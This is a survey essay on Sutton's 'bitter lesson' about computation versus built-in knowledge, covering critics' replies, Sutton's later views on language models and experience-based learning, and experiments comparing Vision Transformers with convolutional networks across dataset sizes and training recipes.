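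AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi from the rules alone, played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, more than anyone could have collected from experts. Rogers adds two more differences between games and text. A game-playing program can choose which positions to learn from, and every result is equally reliable, whereas a language model has to learn from the texts that people happened to write, whose quality depends on why people wrote them.

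Extra computation is still useful when the data are fixed, because researchers can use it to train larger models, try more settings and train on augmented copies of the data. But augmentation relies on the kind of knowledge that Sutton tells researchers not to build in.

Two of Sutton's four cases, speech and vision, depended on examples that people had collected. The datasets grew as well, so cheaper computation can't be the whole explanation for progress in those fields. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, made a similar point a month after the essay, saying that nobody can settle whether we need human-designed models "without talking about the availability of data" (quoted in Clark, 2019, a newsletter on AI research).

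### Brooks, Whiteson and Nielsen

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). His first example was convolution, which humans designed into the front of the network so that it could handle objects appearing anywhere in the frame. He wrote that making a network learn this as well would increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude. He also argued that most problems still needed a person to design a suitable architecture and training procedure, so human ingenuity had moved to that design work.

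Shimon Whiteson, a reinforcement-learning researcher at Oxford, made a related objection on Twitter. Whiteson agreed that researchers had thrown out many attempts to build in knowledge, but pointed out that the methods that made massive computation useful also rest on human ideas, such as convolution and the LSTM, a recurrent network with a specially designed memory cell. Research normally means trying many ideas and keeping the few that work, and Whiteson counted those few as successful human knowledge. Whiteson also argued that Sutton's point about complexity supports building in knowledge, because search and learning will get nowhere in an endlessly complex world without the right priors to narrow the problem down.

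One can answer Whiteson that some built-in ideas are more general than others. A rule about rooks is no use for recognising speech, while a memory cell or a better way of adjusting weights helps with many problems, and Sutton explicitly wants people to build in general methods. This answer covers much of Whiteson's list, but not convolution, which makes a specific assumption about how images work. It also risks being circular, because Sutton's lesson can never be wrong if every design that survives counts as general. A fairer test would be whether a component works, unchanged, on problems its designers weren't thinking about. Attention passes this test more easily than convolution, and hand-written chess rules fail it.

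Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, points out in notes on the essay that Deep Blue evaluated about 200 million positions per second at its peak but scored them using roughly 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge. For example, a rook is worth more on a file with no pawns in its way, and Deep Blue gave it about half that extra value if a pawn blocked the file but could capture an enemy pawn. Its designers wrote that this feature was critically important in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen therefore calls Deep Blue a hybrid of knowledge and search, which makes Sutton's leading example weaker than it looks in the essay.

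AlphaZero has no such features and plays far better, so chess eventually bore out Sutton's claim. But Nielsen objects that "ultimately", the word Sutton uses, could mean 5 years or 100, and doesn't help someone choose a method now. Nielsen guesses that Deep Blue would have easily beaten an AlphaZero built in 1997. This is plausible because AlphaZero's self-play in chess kept 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips busy for nine hours, and at peak rates the fastest supercomputer of 1997 would have needed several centuries to do as many operations. Building in chess knowledge was therefore the right decision for a team that had to compete in 1997 with the computers of the time.

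Nielsen's notes also cover domains where the knowledge is exact. The physicist Kyle Cranmer says that some problems in lattice field theory, which simulates particle physics on a grid, are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once the network enforces the known symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind concludes that Sutton's lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to write as mathematics. A reader commenting on Brooks's post recommends encoding knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, which is not easy.

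Nielsen also gives a broader counterexample, factoring large integers, where better algorithms have contributed far more than faster chips. This seems less damaging because Sutton was writing about AI. Nielsen thinks that restricting the lesson to AI avoids the problem by definition, but factoring has an exact mathematical description that speech and vision lack.

Brooks also objected that large-scale training was becoming too expensive for universities, that the growth of computing power on a single chip was slowing sharply, and that self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computing while a human brain uses 20. But Sutton's argument depends on the cost of a unit of computation, which can fall even if general-purpose chips don't get faster. Nielsen guessed that a further millionfold improvement was possible over a few decades, partly through specialised hardware. Brooks expected specialised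 chips to lock the field into particular networks, but so far the popular ones have mainly sped up matrix multiplication, which MLPs, convolutional networks and transformers all use.

Brooks's other example was a stop sign with pieces of tape on it, which a convolutional network read as a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would do this, he argued, because people know that stop signs are red and recognise red in any light. The example is weak evidence about ordinary driving, because Kevin Eykholt and colleagues, who ran the experiment, had calculated where to put the tape to fool that network. Brooks's next argument is stronger. If the remedy is a huge training set whose labels teach the network about colour, people are still supplying the knowledge through the data. This objection became much more important with language models.

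### Do language models fit the lesson?

A large language model learns mainly by predicting the next token in text that people wrote. Many in the industry cite the essay as a reason to make such models bigger. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview, Patel asked Sutton whether the models are an example of the lesson. Sutton answered that they are a way of using massive computation, up to the limits of the internet, and also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience, by trying actions and seeing which ones achieve a goal, to overtake them. Language models would then be another case in which a system built on human knowledge did well at first and later fell behind.

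Patel asked why one couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". His explanation, which he called speculation, was that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach. That is an argument about how researchers behave, but the technical evidence is more favorable to starting with structure, since the best networks in d'Ascoli and colleagues' experiment started out convolutional and then lost that constraint.

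AlphaGo learned Go first from human games, and AlphaZero, which used none, was stronger. Patel points out in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that both were better than any human. On this reading, the human games did no harm but stopped helping much at a large enough scale. Patel also borrows a comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The supply is limited, but a civilisation could hardly have gone from water wheels to solar panels without fossil fuels.

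Patel also argues that learning from experience often can't start without human data. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, has helped models win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but a randomly initialised model would never have earned a reward to learn from. Suppose, for illustration, that a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets a reward only if all of them are right. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time succeeds once in $10^{20}$ attempts. If imitating people has raised that to 80%, the model succeeds about once in 87 attempts and has rewards to learn from. Go doesn't have this problem because one side wins nearly every game, however badly both play.

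Human text serves here as a soft prior, since later training can override it. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, accepts Sutton's point that animals don't learn by imitation but says that it overlooks an extraordinary saving in computation, because a system that discarded what evolution and culture have already learned would have to use computation to learn it again. Rogers instead takes up Brooks's point about the data. She argues that scaling has made language models more dependent on handcrafted knowledge, and that training on model-generated text doesn't change this, because the model's knowledge came from people. She expects the dependence to last wherever human knowledge is a large part of what a system has to model.

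The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-time critic of language models, took the interview as a change of mind. His *Game over for pure LLMs* listed "even Sutton, the patron saint of scaling" among those who had come round. But Sutton hadn't held the position Marcus ascribed to him. The 2019 essay recommends search and learning, and its main examples are programs that generated their own games. Sutton had changed the scope of his argument, though. The essay counted huge training sets for speech as part of the success of general methods, whereas by 2025 he was treating human data as a form of built-in knowledge. He also told Patel that the lesson was an observation about one 70-year period and "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years".

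Sutton also said in the interview that when deep networks generalise well, it is because researchers tried things until they found a representation that did, and that nothing in gradient descent would have produced it. This is close to Whiteson's view that the successful methods contain a lot of human design. But Sutton's claim is too strong, because Goldblum and colleagues found that even untrained networks are biased towards simple answers, although nobody had designed them to be.

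### Learning from experience

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen, the AI company run by the programmer John Carmack, and started Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) reports that they want an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, the figure Brooks had quoted for the human brain. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the same year, Sutton restated the lesson as a preference for learning methods that scale with computation. He said this doesn't rule out "fancy algorithms" that scale. When an interviewer suggested that the contrast was with methods that scale with data, Sutton replied that it was with methods that scale with human input.

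The correction matters for the crossover question because an agent that collects its own data can learn from more of it as computation gets cheaper. A self-play program can too, but it needs someone to write down the rules. Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they scaled enormously and then ran into the finite size of the internet. He also called synthetic data, which programs or other models generate, "a big mistake". His reason is what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. On this view, a simulated world is always small and partly wrong, and an agent has to keep correcting its approximations.

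The interviewers objected that newer self-driving companies train largely in simulation and do well. Javed replied that engineers build those simulators, find where they differ from real roads and fix them, so human effort limits progress. He proposed that the agent learn its own simulator from experience and correct it when its predictions fail. Sutton said that no system yet learns a model of its world and then plans with it. DeepMind's MuZero does this for board games and Atari games. Javed narrowed the claim to models whose abstractions the system finds for itself.

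The two also described the kind of structure they are happy to design. Networks that learn from one example at a time tend to overwrite what they already know (catastrophic forgetting). Sutton's remedy is to give every weight its own learned step size, so that most weights barely change, and to keep adding new units with random weights throughout training, because ordinary training reduces the variety that the initial random weights provide. Neither method relies on assumptions about images, language or physics. He also said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that they had been enemies only in practice.

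Sutton has not softened his position on symmetry. At a conference in July 2026, he described three-dimensional space and the laws of physics as contents of one particular world, which an agent should discover for itself (Hu, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, "Turing Award winner Richard Sutton"). That is a strange reason for a chemist to leave rotational symmetry out of a network that will only ever see molecules in three dimensions. It makes more sense as advice about a general agent, which Sutton is trying to build. He told the conference that he could not yet implement the full design, and that general intelligence might take another 5, 10 or 20 years.

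## 2020 to 2021: Vision Transformers overtake convolutional networks as datasets grow

In late 2020, a year and a half after Sutton's essay, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google Research tested whether computer vision still needed convolution. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), they took the transformer used in language research, changed it as little as they could, and trained it to classify photographs. The resulting Vision Transformer (ViT) was less accurate than convolutional networks when trained on 1.3 million images and more accurate when trained on 303 million. The team also measured roughly how many images ViT needed to overtake them.

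### From pixels to patches

Attention compares every input with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of inputs. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so using each pixel as an input would take about 2.5 billion comparisons in every layer. ViT instead cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 inputs and about 38,000 comparisons.

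With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies the list by a learned matrix $E$, the same one for every patch, to get a vector. It puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, and then adds a learned position embedding to each vector so that the network can tell the patches apart:

$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\ x^1E;\ x^2E;\ \dots;\ x^NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

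The rest is an ordinary transformer. Attention layers move information between patches, and small MLPs process each patch separately. At the end, a classifier predicts the category from the class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues built three sizes, Base (86 million weights), Large (307 million) and Huge (632 million). ViT-L/16 means the Large model with 16-pixel patches.

ViT still relies on built-in knowledge that images are two-dimensional when it cuts an image into patches and when the image size changes. The team pre-trained the network on a big dataset at 224 by 224 pixels, then fine-tuned it (continued the training on the target task) at 384 by 384, which increased the number of patches from 196 to 576. They got position embeddings for the new patches by interpolating between the old ones, which requires knowing that the 196 old ones form a 14-by-14 grid. The network has to learn everything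 else about the layout, because the embeddings start out with no information about which patches are neighbours. ViT does keep some weight sharing, since $E$ and the MLPs apply the same weights to every patch.

Later work suggests that patches mainly save computation. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) found that transformers work well with single pixels as inputs. In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) shrank the patches from 16 pixels to one and raised ImageNet accuracy from 82.6% to 84.6%, using a sequence model whose computation grows linearly with length. They attribute the gain to information that large patches lose. But in a ViT-Base, $E$ turns 768 numbers into 768 numbers, so it need not lose information, and the extra computation may explain some of the improvement.

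### From 1.3 million images to 303 million

The convolutional baseline was a ResNet, a 2015 design with skip connections. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) had adapted it to very large datasets by changing how it normalises its activations, and the largest BiT model held several accuracy records.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained ViTs on three datasets. ImageNet has 1.3 million images, and ImageNet-21k has 14 million in 21,000 categories. JFT, which belongs to Google, has 303 million in about 18,000. They then fine-tuned each network on ImageNet and tested it there. To help ViT on the smaller datasets, they tuned three standard defences against overfitting: a penalty on large weights, randomly switching off units, and softened labels. Bhojanapalli (2021) later tabulated the accuracy of both families, mostly on images of 384 by 384 pixels:

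| Network | ImageNet (1.3M) | ImageNet-21k (14M) | JFT (303M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50x1 (small) | 76.8% | 80.1% | 79.0% |
| ResNet-152x4 (largest) | 80.4% | 84.8% | 87.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 84.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 76.5% | 85.1% | 87.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | – | 85.1% | 88.3% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the Large ViT did worse than the Base one, even with extra regularisation, so adding computation without adding data does not always improve results. The effect depends on how the computation is used. Cutting the patch size from 32 pixels to 16 roughly quadruples the computation, and it raised the Base model's accuracy from 73.4% to 77.9% on the same 1.3 million images.

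Vision Transformers and ResNets were about equally accurate when trained on 14 million images. With 303 million, the Huge ViT was one percentage point more accurate than the largest ResNet. The Large ViT was no more accurate than that ResNet at this image size, but it took far less computation to train.

The small networks in both families stopped improving, so the plateau is not specific to convolution. With 21 times as many images, ViT-B/16 barely improved and the small ResNet got slightly worse. Kolesnikov and colleagues had already found that data and model size must grow together. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) found that performance on vision tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of training images, up to 300 million.

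The best result was 88.55%, from ViT-H/14 after pre-training on JFT and fine-tuning on larger images. The largest BiT model reached 87.54%. But Noisy Student, a convolutional network that used JFT without its labels, had already reached 88.4 to 88.5%, so ViT-H/14 set the new record by a very small margin.

*Transformers for Image Recognition at Scale* (Houlsby and Weissenborn, 2020), Google's summary of the work, compared ViT's 77.9% accuracy when trained on ImageNet alone with 85.8% for the best convolutional network trained without extra data. Most of that eight-point gap is due to factors other than ViT's lack of convolution. The 85.8% figure matches the 85.80% that *MaxUp* (2020) reported for an EfficientNet, a newer convolutional design, trained with heavy data augmentation and using images of 845 by 845 pixels, nearly five times as many pixels as ViT had. The ResNets in the table are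 a closer comparison, and ViT-B/16 was 2.5 points behind the largest of them and about a point ahead of the smallest.

### Where the curves cross

The three datasets differ in their categories and labels as well as their size, so comparing results across them doesn't isolate the effect of size. To isolate it, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of JFT with 9, 30 and 90 million images, and on the full set. They used the same settings throughout and added no regularisation for the smaller subsets, because they wanted to compare the architectures themselves. To save computation, they skipped fine-tuning and instead froze each network, fitted a linear classifier to its outputs using a few labelled ImageNet images per category, and measured the classifier's accuracy.

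"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compared transformers and convolutional networks that use similar amounts of compute. ViT-B/32, which is slightly faster than a ResNet-50, did much worse than the ResNet when pre-trained on 9 million images and better with 90 million or more. The same happened with a larger pair, ViT-L/16 and ResNet-152x2, so the crossover for both pairs lies somewhere between 9 and 90 million images. After pre-training on the full dataset and fine-tuning, the transformers led in accuracy by 3.2 percentage points in the small pair (80.7% against 77.5%) and 1.3 in the large one (86.3% against 85.0%).

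The tenfold range locates the crossover only loosely, and training without regularisation probably moved it towards larger datasets. "An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" found strong regularisation to be key when training ViT from scratch on ImageNet, so a ViT with well-chosen settings would likely have done better on the 9-million subset. Augmentation had the same effect in the invented example earlier.

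### The cost of equal accuracy

For the compute comparison, the team trained ResNets, ViTs and hybrids on all of JFT, so that the amount of data would not limit their performance. In a hybrid, a ResNet processes the image first and a transformer takes its output in place of patches. The table shows a selection of these networks, with training compute in units of $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations.

| Network | Training cost | ImageNet accuracy |
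|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 55 | 80.7% |
| Hybrid, ResNet-50 + ViT-B/32 | 106 | 84.9% |
| ViT-L/32 | 196 | 84.4% |
| ResNet-152x2 | 563 | 85.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 1,567 | 87.1% |
| Hybrid, ResNet-50 + ViT-L/16 | 1,668 | 87.1% |
| ResNet-200x3 | 3,306 | 87.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | 4,262 | 88.1% |

ViT needed about a quarter to half as much computation as a ResNet to reach the same average accuracy on five test datasets. For instance, ViT-L/16 came within 0.1 points of ResNet-200x3 with less than half the computation.

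The hybrids are the most interesting rows in the table for the question of built-in structure. A little convolution helped when computation was limited, and the smaller hybrid beat ViT-L/32 with about half the computation. With more computation, the hybrid and the pure transformer tied. This somewhat surprised Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who had expected convolution to help at any size. Computation was the scarce resource rather than data, since every network had the same 303 million images.

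The savings in pre-training compute between the largest models are bigger than those in the controlled study, but less reliable. Pre-training ViT-H/14 took 2,500 core-days on Google's TPU chips and ViT-L/16 took 680, against 9,900 for the largest BiT model. But that BiT model made 40 passes through JFT, and no ViT made more than 14. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that such figures depend on training schedules and optimisers as well as architecture, which is why they ran the controlled study.

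Both the ResNets and the ViTs in the study were still gaining accuracy at their largest sizes. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) later trained a ViT with two billion weights, which reached 90.45% accuracy on ImageNet.

### What the network learned about position and locality

In the trained ViT, patches that are close together or in the same row or column have similar position embeddings, although nothing in the architecture arranges them in a grid. This explains why building in the grid didn't help. With a linear classifier fitted to five images per category, ViT-B/16 scored 64.2% with plain numbered positions and 64.0% with embeddings that encode row and column. It still scored 61.4% with no position information, so it can recognise most photographs from unordered patches.

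To see whether ViT had also learned to attend locally, the team measured how far across the image each attention head reaches. (Heads are the attention operations that run in parallel within a transformer layer.) In the lowest layers, some heads attended to most of the image, while others attended mostly to nearby patches. In the second half of the network, most heads attended widely. The local heads were less pronounced in hybrids, which suggests that they serve the same function as the early convolutional layers in a ResNet.

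Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that large ViTs learned local attention in their lower layers when trained on JFT, but not when trained only on ImageNet. They also found that the features computed by first-layer heads became steadily less similar to those in the lower layers of a ResNet as the heads attended over longer distances.

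So some of what ViT learned from the extra images is built into convolution, but probably not most of it. Raghu and colleagues also trained ViTs on parts of JFT. With only 3% of it, about 9 million images, the lower layers were already very similar to those of a network trained on the full dataset, while the higher layers needed much more data. ViT clearly performed worse than the ResNet at 9 million images, which suggests that its shortfall at that size was mainly in the higher layers.

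A ViT can also learn local attention without a large dataset. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) trained a ViT with 2.4 million weights on 40,000 small photographs from CIFAR-100. They measured how far its most local attention head reached on average, as a share of the image's diagonal. Pasting rectangles of one training image into another reduced that reach from 32% to 2% and raised test accuracy from 48.5% to 55.1%. Varying colours and shapes instead raised accuracy just as much, to 55.2%, but the most local head still reached 25% of the diagonal. Local attention is therefore not the only way to do better with few images, although each figure comes from a single training run.

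### Does scale trump inductive bias?

Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". Their experiments controlled for several other possible explanations. All the networks in the controlled comparisons learned from the same images with the same optimiser, Adam. Researchers usually train ResNets with plain stochastic gradient descent, so the team compared the two optimisers on ResNets and found Adam slightly better on average over five datasets. For fine-tuning the ResNets, they tried both their own settings and BiT's and kept the better result. They also removed test images from the training sets.

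One weakness of the comparison is ViT's baseline, a five-year-old ResNet design that had been tuned for large datasets but otherwise little improved. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) notes that ResNets reached similar accuracy once researchers trained them with modern procedures. A stronger convolutional baseline would have changed the dataset size at which ViT overtook it.

Outsiders could not check the JFT results because the dataset is not public. Synced's *Farewell Convolutions* (2020) included this objection while the ViT paper was still under anonymous review. Results on the public ImageNet-21k give partial support, since ViT matched ResNets there, but its clear lead depends on Google's private images.

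Software assigned JFT's labels automatically, and Kolesnikov and colleagues estimated that about 20% of them were noisy. In 2020 it was unclear whether Vision Transformers would keep their lead with other kinds of training signal. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried pre-training ViT-B/16 without labels by having it predict the average colour of hidden patches. It reached 79.9% on ImageNet, two points better than training from scratch but four points worse than pre-training with labels. Noisy Student's near-tie with ViT-H/14 also suggests that the lead may have depended on labels, because Noisy Student used JFT's images without their labels, though it took about five times the computation.

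The sentence also covers more kinds of image than the experiments did. In a set of 19 small transfer tasks, ViT-H/14 led on everyday photographs and on tasks about geometry, but not on medical and satellite images. Six years later, *nnFoundation* (2026) compared the two families on three-dimensional radiology scans, starting from 630,000 public volumes and training the networks without labels to fill in hidden parts of each scan. Increasing model size improved the transformers substantially but brought the convolutional networks no consistent benefit. The two families thus differed in the same way in how they respond to size, on another kind of image and without JFT's labels. The team still chose to finish both a small convolutional network and a large transformer.

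## 2021 to 2023: what moves the crossover in images

Dosovitskiy and colleagues put the crossover between Vision Transformers and ResNets between 9 and 90 million images. They used one training recipe and a five-year-old convolutional design, and both choices strongly affected the result. Over the next three years, other teams improved the recipe, the transformer and the convolutional network. In one of their comparisons, the transformer catches up at about 640,000 images, while in another it has no clear lead after 3 billion.

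### More from the same 1.3 million images

The first improvement changed only the training. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) trained ViT-B/16, which has 86 million weights, on ImageNet alone. Their version, DeiT, reached 81.8% accuracy on images of 224 by 224 pixels. After fine-tuning at 384 by 384, it reached 83.1%, compared with 77.9% from Google's training. Training DeiT took 53 hours on one machine with eight GPUs.

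Most of the gain came from much heavier data augmentation. RandAugment applies random distortions of colour and shape. Mixup blends two photographs, and their labels, in the same proportion, and CutMix pastes a rectangle of one photograph into another. Repeated augmentation puts several altered copies of each image into the same batch. When Touvron and colleagues removed Mixup and CutMix together, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 75.8%. Removing only repeated augmentation lowered it to 76.5%. Without either random erasing, which blanks out part of the image, or stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training, accuracy stayed below 5%, possibly because the other settings no longer suited the network.

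They also used distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the answers of a teacher network. Their student had an extra input vector, similar to the class token, whose output was trained to match the teacher's predicted label. The teacher's architecture mattered more than its accuracy. A transformer teacher with 81.8% accuracy produced a student with 81.9%, while convolutional teachers with 80.0% and 81.7% both produced students with 82.7%. With the best convolutional teacher, longer training and larger images, the student reached 85.2%, a point more than the same architecture had reached after pre-training on 303 million images.

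Touvron and colleagues think the student probably inherits some of the teacher's convolutional bias, though they say the question is hard to settle formally. After distillation, the transformer disagreed with its convolutional teacher on 10.2% of test images, while a transformer trained only on labels disagreed with that teacher on 13.3%. A simpler explanation is that a teacher with the same architecture as the student makes similar mistakes and so has less to add.

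Convolutional networks outperformed DeiT on equal terms. DeiT's best teacher, a convolutional network called RegNetY with 84 million weights, scored 82.9% against DeiT's 81.8% after training on the same images with the same augmentation. With no pre-training and up to 7,200 passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the convolutional network scored 98.0% and DeiT scored 97.5%.

*How to train your ViT?* (Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) found that augmentation and regularisation can improve Vision Transformers about as much as ten times more training data. It tested 28 combinations on models of several sizes. The best models trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images did about as well as the same models trained on the 13 million images of ImageNet-21k without either technique. With augmentation and longer training on ImageNet-21k, ViT-L/16 reached 87.1% accuracy, the same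 as Google had obtained from JFT, and ViT-B/16 beat its JFT result by two points.

Augmentation reduces the number of images needed, but not the computation. Steiner and colleagues found that reaching a given accuracy took about the same compute whether they added data or augmentation. When they trained on 13 million images without increasing the compute, almost every kind of augmentation made all but the largest models worse. It began to help more of them only when they trained ten times longer. Augmentation therefore lets extra computation substitute for extra data, which must be possible if Sutton's argument is to apply to photographs.

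Data augmentation and longer training also substitute less well for real images when the model is large or the dataset is very small. ViT-L/16 reached at best 77.2% accuracy when trained on 1.3 million images, against 84.5% with similar compute on 13 million. On a dataset of about 3,000 photographs of pets, no recipe brought a transformer trained from scratch close to a pre-trained one, even with 300,000 passes through the data. When Steiner and colleagues tested models on 19 other tasks, those trained on more real images did clearly better, although their ImageNet scores were close. This makes sense, because recolouring a photograph does not add a new subject to the dataset.

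### An optimiser that uses no knowledge of images

Steiner and colleagues left out ResNets, so their study measures how far the transformer's learning curve moved but not where it now crosses the convolutional one. Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, trained both families on the same subsets of ImageNet. They had noticed that Vision Transformers end training at sharp minima, where a small change to the weights raises the training loss a lot. Sharp minima often go with poor performance on new data.

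Their remedy was an existing method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Ordinary training lowers the loss $L$ at the current weights $w$. SAM lowers the worst loss anywhere within a distance $\rho$ of them:

$$\min_w \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon)$$

Each update first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary update.

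With only light augmentation, SAM raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-152 from 78.5% to 79.3%. ViT-B/16 gained much more, from 74.6% to 79.9%. The table shows results for smaller random samples, with and without the strong augmentation that transformers usually get.

| Training images | ResNet-152, plain | ViT-B/16, plain | ResNet-152, SAM | ViT-B/16, SAM | ResNet-152, SAM and augmentation | ViT-B/16, SAM and augmentation |
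|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 78.5% | 74.6% | 79.3% | 79.9% | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| 640,000 | 74.2% | 64.9% | 75.6% | 75.4% | 75.5% | 75.8% |
| 320,000 | 68.0% | 52.4% | 70.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% | 65.6% |
| 128,000 | 54.6% | 32.8% | 57.1% | 46.1% | 59.5% | 45.7% |

With the plain recipe, the curves don't cross in this range. With SAM they cross just above 640,000 images, and with SAM and augmentation somewhere between 320,000 and 640,000. Below 320,000 images, the transformer trails with every recipe, and it is still 14 points behind at 128,000. The comparison also depends on the size of the ResNet. One with 236 million weights, nearly three times as many as ViT-B/16, reached 81.1% with SAM on the full dataset.

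Unlike augmentation, SAM uses no knowledge of images, only a soft bias towards flat solutions. Networks with less built-in structure gained more accuracy from it: 0.8 points for ResNet-152, 2.7 for a hybrid of ResNet and transformer, 5.3 for ViT-B/16, and 11.0 for a network made only of MLPs. This suggests that part of convolution's advantage on small datasets is general protection against overfitting, which other methods can also provide. Flatness may not be the whole mechanism, though, since strong augmentation raised ViT-B/16's accuracy to 79.6% while more than doubling its sharpness in the worst direction. SAM helped less when there was more data, adding 1.4 points for ViT-B/16 after pre-training on ImageNet-21k.

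### Convolution that the network can unlearn

The next idea was to give the transformer a convolutional bias that it could drop. d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, built on the earlier discovery that converted convolutional networks do better once training can change all their weights. They replaced the attention in the first ten of a transformer's twelve layers with a mixture of two kinds, so that the weight patch $i$ gives to patch $j$ is, up to a final normalisation,

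$$A_{ij} = (1-g)\,A_{ij}^{\text{content}} + g\,A_{ij}^{\text{position}}$$

The first term is ordinary attention, and the second depends only on the relative position of the two patches. At the start, each of a layer's nine heads concentrates its positional attention on one cell of the 3-by-3 block of patches around patch $i$, so together the heads behave like a 3-by-3 convolution filter. The gate $g$ starts at 0.73 for every head, and training can move it anywhere between 0 and 1.

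On all of ImageNet, the small ConViT reached 81.4% and the small DeiT 79.9%. With half the images they scored 78.2% and 74.6%, with a tenth 59.6% and 48.0%, and with a twentieth (about 64,000 images) 47.8% and 34.8%. The gap narrows as data increases, but ConViT stays ahead over this range. ConViT had 27 million weights against DeiT's 22 million, so a little of the difference may be due to size. Its 59.6% on a tenth of ImageNet is about the same as the 59.5% that Chen and colleagues got from a ResNet-152 with SAM and augmentation, although ConViT had ten times the usual number of passes through the data.

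After training, the gates in layers 6 to 10 had fallen to about zero, so these layers no longer used position or acted as convolutions, while some heads in the first five layers still relied on position. Another test froze all ten layers in their convolutional starting state, so that only the last two layers and the small MLPs between the frozen layers could learn. Trained on a tenth of the data, this model scored 54.3%, compared with 47.8% for an ordinary transformer of similar size. On the full dataset it scored only half a point lower than the transformer.

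Dai, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *CoAtNet*, used the same division of labour but fixed it in advance. They compared five networks of similar size and compute. One was a transformer on patches, and the others had four main stages, the first always convolutional and the rest either convolutional or attention-based. They trained each on ImageNet and on JFT with no augmentation or regularisation. On ImageNet, the networks with more convolution had a smaller gap between training and test performance, and the patch transformer had by far the largest. On JFT, the fully convolutional network came last, and the two best networks, ahead of the patch transformer, had two or three attention stages after the convolutional ones. The one with two transferred better to ImageNet, so Dai and colleagues chose it.

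Their attention stages also had relative position built in, through a learned number $w_{i-j}$ added to the score for each pair of patches before the softmax. Adding this number raised accuracy from 83.8% to 84.1% with ImageNet alone, and from 87.4% to 87.9% after pre-training on ImageNet-21k.

With no extra data, the largest CoAtNet reached 86.0% accuracy, matching the best convolutional network. After pre-training on 13 million images, CoAtNet reached 88.56%, about the same as the 88.55% ViT-H/14 reached after pre-training on JFT, which has 23 times as many images. That ratio overstates the architecture's advantage, because better training alone got Steiner and colleagues' plain transformer to 87.1% with the same 13 million images. With 3 billion images, CoAtNet reached 90.88%, a record at the time. A smaller version matched the two-billion-weight ViT-G/14 at 90.45% with less than a quarter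 of its training compute.

This differs from the result in the original ViT experiments, where hybrids helped on a small compute budget but only matched the pure transformer on a large one. Those hybrids put an existing ResNet in front of the transformer. In CoAtNet the convolutional stages grow with the rest of the network, which may be why they were still useful at 3 billion images.

### Networks with almost no image structure

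If better training makes up for missing convolution, it might make up for missing attention too. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) presents a network built from MLPs alone. The network cuts the image into patches, as ViT does, then alternates between an MLP that processes each patch separately and one that mixes each feature across patches, with a separate weight for each pair of positions. These weights are the same for every image, whereas attention computes new ones for each image.

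After pre-training on JFT, the largest Mixer reached 87.9%, less than a point behind ViT-H/14, but it overfitted badly on small datasets. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, a Mixer with 59 million weights and the plain training recipe scored 66.4% when trained on all of ImageNet and 21.0% when trained on a tenth of it. SAM and augmentation raised these scores to 78.1% and 51.0%. The 51.0% is well above the transformer's 45.7%, so a network with less built-in structure did not always need more data once the training suited it.

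Chen and colleagues also removed the softmax from ViT-B/16 to test how much inductive bias attention itself has. The softmax requires attention weights to be positive and sum to one. Without this restriction, the network fitted its training images better, but its test accuracy fell from 74.6% to 70.5%, so the restriction helped it generalize.

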